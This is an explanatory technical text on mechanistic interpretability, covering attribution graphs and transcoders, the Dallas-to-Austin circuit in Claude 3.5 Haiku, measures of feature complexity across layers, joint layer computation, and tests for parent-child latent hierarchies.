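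Here is an invented example with a stream of only two dimensions. A "Texas" latent has an activation of 3 and writes $(1, 0)$ into layer 5 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ into layer 6, which sum to $(1.5, 0.5)$. A "say Austin" latent in layer 8 has the encoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. If both are at the same token and the stream is the only route, the edge is

$$3 \times (1.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 3.9$$

Suppose instead that "say Austin" is at a later token, and the only route is a head in layer 7 that swaps the two numbers and has an attention weight of 0.5. The vector arrives as $(0.25, 0.75)$, and the edge is

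$$3 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.8) = 2.25$$

The total input to a latent is the sum of its incoming edges. If the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 2.25, other latents contribute −1, and an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 1.75, and "say Austin" fires if its threshold is 1. Without "Texas", the total is −0.5 and it stays off. It also stays off on a prompt where the attention weight is 0.2 instead of 0.5, because the edge is then 0.9 and the total is 0.4.

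An attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers then drop the nodes with the least influence on the output. Dropping about nine nodes in ten reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers manually group latents with similar roles.

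### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

In the graph, a group of Dallas latents has positive edges to a group of Texas latents. Latents for the word "capital" have positive edges to a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the two-step chain.

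Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group reduced activity in the Texas and "say Austin" groups, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group reduced activity in "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely changed the Texas group. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

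In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues took a group of California latents from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain this, since the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The later layers must be able to take a state from these latents and produce its capital. The test does not measure how much of the original answer came from this process and how much from the memorized link. Some swaps also needed stronger activations, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

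In the graph, the general feature "say a capital" (the parent) also promotes the more specific "say Austin" (its child). InceptionV1 did the opposite, computing a general dog-head feature from features for left-facing and right-facing heads. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this too, with its latents for harmful requests taking input from latents for particular kinds of harm. So a network can compute either the parent or the child first.

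### How much an intervention confirms

The design of the experiments guarantees some of their agreement with the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns during their interventions, as well as the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. If the graph has an edge from A to B, inhibiting A then lowers B almost automatically, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the output.

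Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graphs. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains are therefore the least certain part of a graph. The individual experiments are also fairly coarse, because researchers usually inhibit whole groups of latents, often by setting them to negative values instead of zero, and pick the layer where the effect is largest.

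*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested a chain more directly in Qwen-3, a family of open models. The 14-billion-parameter version continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which fits the coming word "accountant". In its graph, accountant latents lead to latents that promote "a" or "an", which lead to the output. Across many prompts of this kind, setting the latents for the coming word to zero made a correct "an" less likely. On prompts where the model had failed, multiplying those latents by five made a correct "an" much more likely, but multiplying random latents did not.

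Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the interventions with all other latents frozen, so that the accountant latents could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the latents now hurt as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the accountant latents act through the middle latents. The graph alone could not establish this, because it would look much the same if the middle latents merely happened to be active.

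### Errors and missing attention

If the transcoder replaces the MLPs without its errors being added back, the outputs often differ from the original model's. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small, using 589,824 latents, of which 79 were active on average. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match on every prompt by construction, so this agreement is not evidence that the latents are right.

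A better measure of a graph is how much of it leads back to error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues use a *replacement score*, the share of the influence on the output that starts from input tokens rather than errors. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents scored 0.61, and per-layer transcoders of the same total size scored 0.37. Their scores were closer on *completeness*, a more lenient measure that counts partial explanations, at 0.80 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness.

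Tracing fails completely on some prompts, which these averages don't show. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published, including Dallas, come from that quarter.

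Attention causes many of the other failures. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes two functions of each attention head. The head selects which token to take information from, and it transforms that information, for example turning a feature for the word X into a feature for "say X" or "the previous token was X". An attribution graph includes the transformation but takes the choice of token as given.

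For instance, suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Models continue with "Sally" because certain attention heads attend to the token that previously followed "Aunt". The graph for this prompt has an edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" but doesn't show how the heads found that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the model's answer, "B", to latents active on option B but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

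The graphs also omit latents that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents switch off when the model recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan, so the graph leaves out latents needed to explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

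### Connections that hold for more than one prompt

A graph describes one output on one input. Goodfire built one for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. An earlier study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. Some of the transcoder's most influential latents matched that behaviour only loosely. One favoured high numbers, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another affected the output only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, so a graph for 1750 would not have shown it.

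A graph for the next token also doesn't cover everything the model represents. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used the same method to trace a linear probe's score. They built one graph for a toxicity probe and one for the next token on the same prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating latents found only in the probe's graph cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating latents found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's latents cut the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases.

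Part of every edge does stay the same across prompts. The contribution that travels only along the residual stream depends on a fixed *virtual weight*, the product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t} \Big\rangle$$

In the invented example, the virtual weight is 1.3. But millions of latents share one stream, so their vectors overlap and almost every pair has some virtual weight, whether or not the two are related. Many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" latent connected it to latents unrelated to games. Ameisen and colleagues checked a larger sample against about 150 million tokens of text. A significant share of even the extremely large positive weights connected latents that never fired together, so these connections had probably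 never affected anything.

To filter them out, they multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

A pair of latents that never fire together scores zero. This also deletes some real connections, because a latent that reliably suppresses another never fires with it. Some tiny weights rank near the top only because their two latents often occur together.

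Virtual weights were easiest to interpret in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on sums of two numbers below 100. Latents for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8" feed a latent for "say a number ending in 5". Without the intermediate step, a latent that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to fire for 1+3 or 2+4, so it couldn't detect "sum is 5". For the same reason, no weighted sum over Thorpe's compositional code can pick out only black circles and white triangles.

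Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it computed 36+59 mostly supported this account. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, but it gave 91.

TWERA can also help distinguish latents that look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both fire on the word "green" when Claude has to name the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The second connects mostly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changes the answer when the question is about the hex value of green.

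To test whether this generalizes, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. In the table, a score of 0 means that Claude always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

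| Information about each latent | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus downstream latents by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual method of labelling a latent, by the texts that activate it, was barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped more than output tokens did, but ten groups is a small sample, and even the best result was far from 0.

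### Latents that copy neurons

This work assumes that learned latents are better units than the model's own neurons. Marks and colleagues' comparison of 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons supported this assumption, but they counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including those of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied transcoder-style attribution to MLP neurons and, in some settings, obtained circuits as sparse and faithful as those built from learned latents.

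In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma models, such latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all activations. For every transcoder but one, they also made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were rare in early layers.

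There is less evidence that the remaining latents are part of the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and the neuron-like latents alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron-like. In one of their two training set-ups, many of the other latents had hardly moved from their random starting directions. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs forced to stay near their random starting directions score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so interpretability scores are a poor guide here.

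Transcoders do capture some things that single neurons miss. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase, while the best neuron almost never did. In one Gemma model, three neurons with several meanings were active for the colour red, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents that stood for red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such latents or whether they only help the transcoder with reconstruction.

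Their main results concern per-layer transcoders, but the Dallas graph used a cross-layer one. In two small open cross-layer transcoders, the latents that wrote most to later layers were the least like any neuron, which they take as preliminary evidence that those connections do not match the original computation. This makes the swap of Texas for California more important as evidence, because it changed the original model's answer and does not depend on the graph's edges being right.

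## Testing whether features grow more complex with depth

Textbooks describe a deep network as a hierarchy in which each layer builds more complex features from those of the layer before. InceptionV1's curve circuit fits this description, but a few well-understood circuits are not enough evidence that the description holds for whole networks.

Researchers often support the claim that features grow more complex with depth by labelling features from different layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) does this for a model of patients' medical records. In layer 0, 45.7% of latents fired on only one type of token, while latents in layer 6 fired on 29.9 types on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar progression for English, from punctuation and function words in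 early layers to phrases, then style and discourse. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the claim because no layer in a list of labelled latents seems to contain only basic building blocks of meaning.

A latent that fires on thirty drug names is broader than a latent that fires on one, but it isn't necessarily more complex, because a network could compute it by looking up each token in a list. The textbook picture also implies stronger, falsifiable claims: that some features need many layers of computation, and that later layers use what earlier layers computed.

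### Scoring a feature by where it becomes readable

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained a dictionary on its penultimate layer to get 10,000 features, then measured how well a linear probe could recover each feature from every earlier layer. Their complexity score for a feature $z$ is

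$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the output of layer $\ell$ for image $x$, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the information about $z$ that a linear probe can extract from it. Ordinary mutual information would be no use here. Encrypting an image preserves all of its information in that sense, even though nobody without the key can read it.

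In an invented example, a network has four layers and a score of 1 means perfect recovery. If a probe recovers "blue sky" at 0.8 in every layer, the feature's complexity is 0.2. If it recovers "whiskers" at 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.25 and the complexity is 0.75.

Fel and colleagues sorted the features into 150 clusters and inspected 30 of them. The simple ones included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Trademarks and parts of people fell in the middle, and the most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. Features that become readable late count as complex by definition, so the score can't by itself confirm that features grow more complex with depth. The wide spread of features, from colours to structured parts, is more informative. The labels are only a rough guide, though, because curves rank among the complex features here even though InceptionV1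 has curve detectors in a fairly early layer.

Fel and colleagues then compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. Like a transformer layer, each block of a ResNet adds its result to its input. The residual branch passes the input on unchanged, and the main branch computes what to add. At every block, the researchers measured how closely each branch's activations matched the final values of the features. For the simple features, the residual branch already carried nearly all the information after about the third block. For the complex features, the match improved gradually in both branches. So the penultimate layer contains features that form at very different depths, and many of the simple ones are carried forward from much earlier layers. This evidence is correlational because it comes from comparing activations, not from removing either branch.

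### When features appear in training, and how much room they take

Simple features also tend to appear earlier in training. Fel and colleagues took the features of the fully trained network and measured how well a probe could recover each one from the penultimate layer at each of 90 epochs (passes through the training data). The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became recoverable was close to 0.5, so there were many exceptions.

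Fel and colleagues also estimated each feature's importance from its average contribution to the network's class scores. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity, but by the end of training the important features were mostly simple. Among the most important 1%, complexity fell during training, even though average complexity rose and then levelled off. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers.

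Complexity scores could also fall during training because features become easier for a linear probe to read, even if the network computes them the same way throughout. The score assumes that features are as easy as possible for the probe to read at every layer, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge is false early in training. Early scores would therefore be too high.

A feature's size in the activations is a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had exactly one job, which was to set one output. The researchers then measured the share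 of variance in the penultimate layer that each feature explained:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(I) - \phi(I) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) \rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi(I)$ is the activation vector for input $I$ with the average subtracted, and $Wf(I)$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi(I)$ from the feature's value.

The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the two main axes of variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible.

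Suppose two independent features each take the value +1 or −1, and the network stores them at right angles with lengths 3 and 1. The longer one explains 90% of the variance, but a probe can read both perfectly. An SAE that omits the longer feature has nine times as much reconstruction error as one that omits the shorter, so training favours the longer one. Fel and colleagues also trained their dictionary to reconstruct activations, so its 10,000 features may include too few complex ones.

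Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. It disappeared only when they also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs, since a network can compute the hard feature through many intermediate steps. They found similar biases in transformers and image networks, but some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed them.

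### Ablating every latent in a layer

If later features are built from earlier ones, removing an earlier feature should change the later ones. The attribution graphs for language models trace such effects one prompt at a time. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) instead ablated every active latent in one layer of Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that treats the genes in a cell as tokens.

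Kendiukhov zeroed each of the 4,065 latents in layer 5 that fired at least 0.1% of the time, using 20 cells from one human cell line, and recorded the changes in latents at layers 6, 11 and 17. An effect counted as an edge if it was larger than half a standard deviation and had a consistency score above 0.7. This gave 1,393,850 edges, about 2.5% of the 56 million possible pairs.

| Property of the layer-5 map | Value |
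|---|---|
| Average edges per latent | 343 |
| Median | 284 |
| Most edges from one latent | 2,138 |
| Latents with more than 1,000 edges | 72 (1.8%) |
| Latents with no edges | 8 |
| Share of edges to layers 6, 11 and 17 | 50%, 32%, 18% |

The network clearly depends on its earlier latents, but not as simply as a dog-head feature depends on a snout feature. The typical latent affects hundreds of others. The most connected one, or *hub*, has a label related to switching genes off.

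An edge doesn't necessarily mean that one feature is built from another. The residual stream carries a latent's direction forward, so removing the latent also weakens any later latent for the same property, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion study of selected latents, gives a likely example. In a chain about DNA damage, the strongest link connects a "DNA damage response" latent in layer 0 to another with the same label in layer 5. The next link, to a latent for the transition into cell division in layer 17, is a better candidate for one feature being computed from a different one.

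Latents without a known biological label are about as common among the top 20 hubs (8, or 40%) as among all latents (46%). Kendiukhov cites those 8 hubs to argue that earlier studies missed important latents by tracing only labelled ones, but the similar percentages give little sign of bias. The companion study gives little sign of it either. Its 30 well-labelled latents from layer 5 had about 116 edges each per downstream layer, compared with about 114 in the full map. Labels don't predict which latents are hubs, which is still a good reason not to select latents by label.

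Another experiment ablated latents in groups of three and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects averaged 0.59 for latents from the same biological pathway, and the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. These results don't establish Kendiukhov's conclusions that the latents are highly redundant and that the model has no features that need several others at once. Suppose a later latent fires only when both A and B are present. Removing A, B or both switches it off, so the ratio is 0.5. If either A or B were enough, which is what redundancy usually means, removing only one would do nothing and the joint effect would exceed the sum. Each group also had one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, and if an earlier latent drives a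 later one, their effects overlap for that reason too.

The method would work on a language model, but the numbers may not apply there. Text is far more varied than twenty cells of one type, so a latent for a rare topic might not fire on any of 20 documents. The map took 17.7 hours on a laptop, and the 10-million-latent transcoder described earlier would need about 2,500 times as many ablations, each on a larger model and many more inputs. Averaging over inputs would also hide context-specific connections that attribution graphs can reveal.

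### What layers compute only together

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether later layers of Llama 3.1 70B use earlier ones. They skipped one layer at a time as the model processed maths problems and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those outputs a lot, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but they seemed to adjust that prediction separately instead of producing results for other layers to build on.

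Models also did not use deeper layers for questions that required more steps of reasoning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the graph in which Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because a model can complete two steps within its first half, and tests with 20 questions per level of difficulty could miss a small shift. Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, so the limit isn't inherent in the architecture. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token of a factual answer needed more layers than the rest. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms the split between composing and refining layers, and reports that the share of composing layers stays about the same as models grow.

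Skipping a layer removes both its own contribution and its influence on later layers. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, separate the two. Suppose layer $i$ adds $g_i(h)$ to the residual stream $h$, and a later layer $j$ adds $g_j$ of whatever it receives. If $F^S(h)$ is the result of running only the layers in $S$, the part that requires both layers is

$$U_{\{i,j\}}(h) = F^{\{i,j\}}(h) - F^{\{i\}}(h) - F^{\{j\}}(h) + h$$

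This equals $g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$, the change in layer $j$'s output caused by layer $i$.

For example, let the stream be a single number that starts at 1. Layer $i$ adds 2, and layer $j$ adds $\max(0, 2h - 1)$. With both layers, the stream goes from 1 to 3, and then layer $j$ adds 5 to make 8. Layer $i$ alone gives 3, and layer $j$ alone gives 2. The joint part is therefore

$$8 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 4$$

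Layer $j$ adds 5 when layer $i$ runs and 1 when it doesn't, so the difference is again 4. Kim and Lim divide this by 5, the size of what layer $j$ adds when layer $i$ runs, which gives a score of 0.8. If layer $j$ added 5 regardless of its input, the score would be 0.

For a larger set of layers $T$, the same principle removes everything that smaller groups can explain:

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h)$$

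Kim and Lim applied this to groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven language models, at checkpoints during training. The table gives average scores at the first and last checkpoints for four of the models. The scores can exceed 1, so they aren't shares of a layer's output.

| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
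| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The scores rose in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, they stayed near their starting level until the model had trained on about 2 billion tokens. In Pythia-410M, joint computation became concentrated in fairly early layers, which fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that models build features mostly in the first half of their layers.

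To test whether the joint part matters, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, this multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same size only doubled it. Subtracting the joint part raised perplexity more in every case, though the difference was sometimes small. For four layers of Amber-7B, it multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector.

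A random vector is a weak control because it mostly misses the directions that later layers use. Subtracting an equally large piece of what the last layer computes on its own would better test whether the joint part is special. A high score also doesn't prove that the layers built a new feature. In the example, a layer $j$ that added a copy of its input would score 0.67, even though it only amplified what was already there. The method shows that these layers are not independent, but it covers only adjacent layers and doesn't identify which features they combine.

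### How later layers change earlier features

In use, a network computes its features from the bottom up, which might suggest that it also learns them in that order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that training the higher layers improves the lower ones. In their example, a simple feature $p = x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$ appears twice in the function that the network has to learn:

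$$p + 0.1\,(p + x_3^2)^2$$

Ideally, a lower layer would learn $p$, and a higher layer would use it to compute the rest. But a lower layer trained alone fits the whole function as well as it can, so it might learn $(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4$ instead. This feature wrongly includes $x_3$ because doing so partly makes up for the missing higher layer. Once a higher layer learns the final term, including $x_3$ in the lower layer no longer improves the fit, and training removes it.

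Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens in a certain class of networks. Let $\alpha_\ell$ be the weight of layer $\ell$'s contribution to the target function, with higher layers contributing less. When the first $\ell$ layers have trained to an error of $\varepsilon$, the squared error in the features of a lower layer $\ell'$ is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2 + \varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}$$

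Suppose the weights of layers 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the bound for layer 2's features is 0.01 when training stops at layer 2, and 0.0001 when layer 3 trains as well.

An experiment with AlexNet, an image classifier, shows the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer for 80 epochs, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again. The proof applies only to networks that square their inputs, are trained with a modified method, and have contributions that shrink steeply from layer to layer. The network's depth must also grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\log\log d$ is only about 2.6 for a million inputs.

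In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, the lower layer learns roughly the right feature and later refines it. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lower layer may be unable to learn a feature until a higher layer has learned something else. In a simplified version of the argument, let $Z$ and $S$ be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the label be $y = ZS$. The average of $yS$ is zero, because $yS$ equals $Z$, which is as often negative as positive. A layer that learns features correlated with the label would therefore miss $S$. If a higher layer already responds to $Z$, the lower layer can instead learn features correlated with $yZ$, which equals $S$.

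Their method chooses features in pairs, each with a lower feature $\chi$ and a higher response $\psi$, to maximize the average of $y\psi\chi$ subject to limits on the size of each. A fur feature, for example, might be useful only in combination with an ear detector. In a synthetic task with features hidden in this way, layer-by-layer training never found them, but the new method and ordinary joint training both did. The theory predicts that, with $d$ inputs, learning the visible features takes about $d^{2.5}$ training examples and learning the hidden ones takes about $d^3$.

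Dandi and colleagues also tested the method on telling animals from vehicles in small photographs. With 5,000 training images, a convolutional network trained this way came within 0.15 percentage points of one trained layer by layer on 50,000 images. On the largest training sets, the method closed only about half of the gap between layer-by-layer and joint training, so joint training also does something the method leaves out. The mathematical argument is strongest near the start of training and treats the surrounding layers as fixed.

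A map of how later features are computed from earlier ones can't show why a network learned the earlier ones. An arrow from a snout detector to a dog-head detector shows that the snout is computed first, but the snout detector may have taken its final form during training only because a dog-head detector was already using it.

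## Finding general and specific features that belong together

A parent feature and its child, such as "bird" and "chicken", can be in the same layer, where no weight or attribution graph connects them. Researchers therefore judge whether two latents belong together by comparing when they fire and which way their vectors point.

### Counting shared tokens

Researchers usually test whether a general latent (the parent) and a specific one (the child) belong together by measuring activation coverage, the share of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent. They accept the pair if coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

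Suppose a child is active on 1,000 tokens and the parent is active on 960 of them, for a coverage of 0.96. The significance of this score depends on how often the parent fires. A latent active on 20% of all tokens would cover about 200 of the 1,000 by chance, give or take 13, for a coverage of 0.20, so a score of 0.96 is not luck. Scores for rare latents are less reliable. If a child fires on only five tokens in the sample, the same frequent latent has a 1 in 3,125 chance of covering all five. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents that were all this rare, the frequent latent would get about eight perfect scores by chance.

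*Masked cosine similarity* also takes the strength of the activations into account. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted it from a 2023 measure by Bricken and colleagues. The original compares two latents' activations on the tokens where the first is active, then on the tokens where the second is active, and keeps the larger similarity. This makes it symmetric, so it can't show which latent is the parent. Bussmann and colleagues use only the tokens where the supposed child is active. If $f_p(x)$ and $f_c(x)$ are the activations of the parent and the child on token $x$, the score is

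$$\mathrm{MCS}(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)^2}}$$

They multiply the result by the child's highest activation divided by the parent's, which gives less weight to latents that barely fire, and accept pairs that score above 0.6. They used this score to link SAEs of increasing size, all trained on a small language model that writes children's stories. Starting from one latent in a small dictionary, they looked for its children in the next larger one, then for those latents' children in the one after that. Some latents had several candidate parents, so the links formed a network rather than a tree. When displaying the links, they kept only each latent's most similar parent.

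If every positive activation is treated as 1, the formula reduces to the square root of coverage. A coverage of 0.96 becomes 0.98, the chance level of 0.20 becomes 0.45, and a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of only 0.36. With the actual activation values, the score also depends on whether the two latents rise and fall together. For example, if a child has activations of 1, 1, 1 and 3 on its four tokens and the parent has 3, 1, 1 and 1 on the same tokens, coverage is 1 because the parent fires every time, but the masked cosine similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

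A general latent has no obvious reason to fire hardest on the same tokens as its child, and including activation strengths in the measure does not seem to help. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the measure, with and without strengths and with and without the rescaling. The version with neither found the most pairs that passed a stricter test Cao and colleagues devised, while the version with both, which is closest to Bussmann and colleagues' choice, found the fewest.

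### A dense latent and a time latent

Cao and colleagues designed the stricter test because coverage can link unrelated latents. They worked mainly with dictionaries of 24,576 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. One latent was active on 20% of their test tokens. Its decoder vector lay close to the main axis of variation in the activations, and they could identify no shared meaning among the tokens that activated it. Yet they report that most of the rarer, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, so coverage alone would make it their parent.

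They attribute this to how often the latent fires, but frequency alone would give a coverage of about 0.20. Part of the rest probably comes from the SAE's design. It is a Tree SAE, which assigns each latent a parent and keeps the latent off unless its parent fires. Every child of the dense latent therefore has perfect coverage, and training tends to assign more children to latents that fire often.

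The second case is a latent for time that fires on words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Under the coverage measure, it has three children. Two fire on more specific expressions of time, one of them on "Monday", but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those political words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. A higher threshold for the parent might remove this child, but the results would then depend on the threshold chosen.

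This latent also comes from a Tree SAE, but the problem is not limited to that design. Cao and colleagues found another unrelated pair, with coverage of about 0.98, in a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries and does not switch children off in this way.

### Checking that the parent helps to build the child

Cao and colleagues propose a second requirement, the *reconstruction condition*. If the parent is real, its decoder vector should supply part of the child's concept. Their score is

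$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

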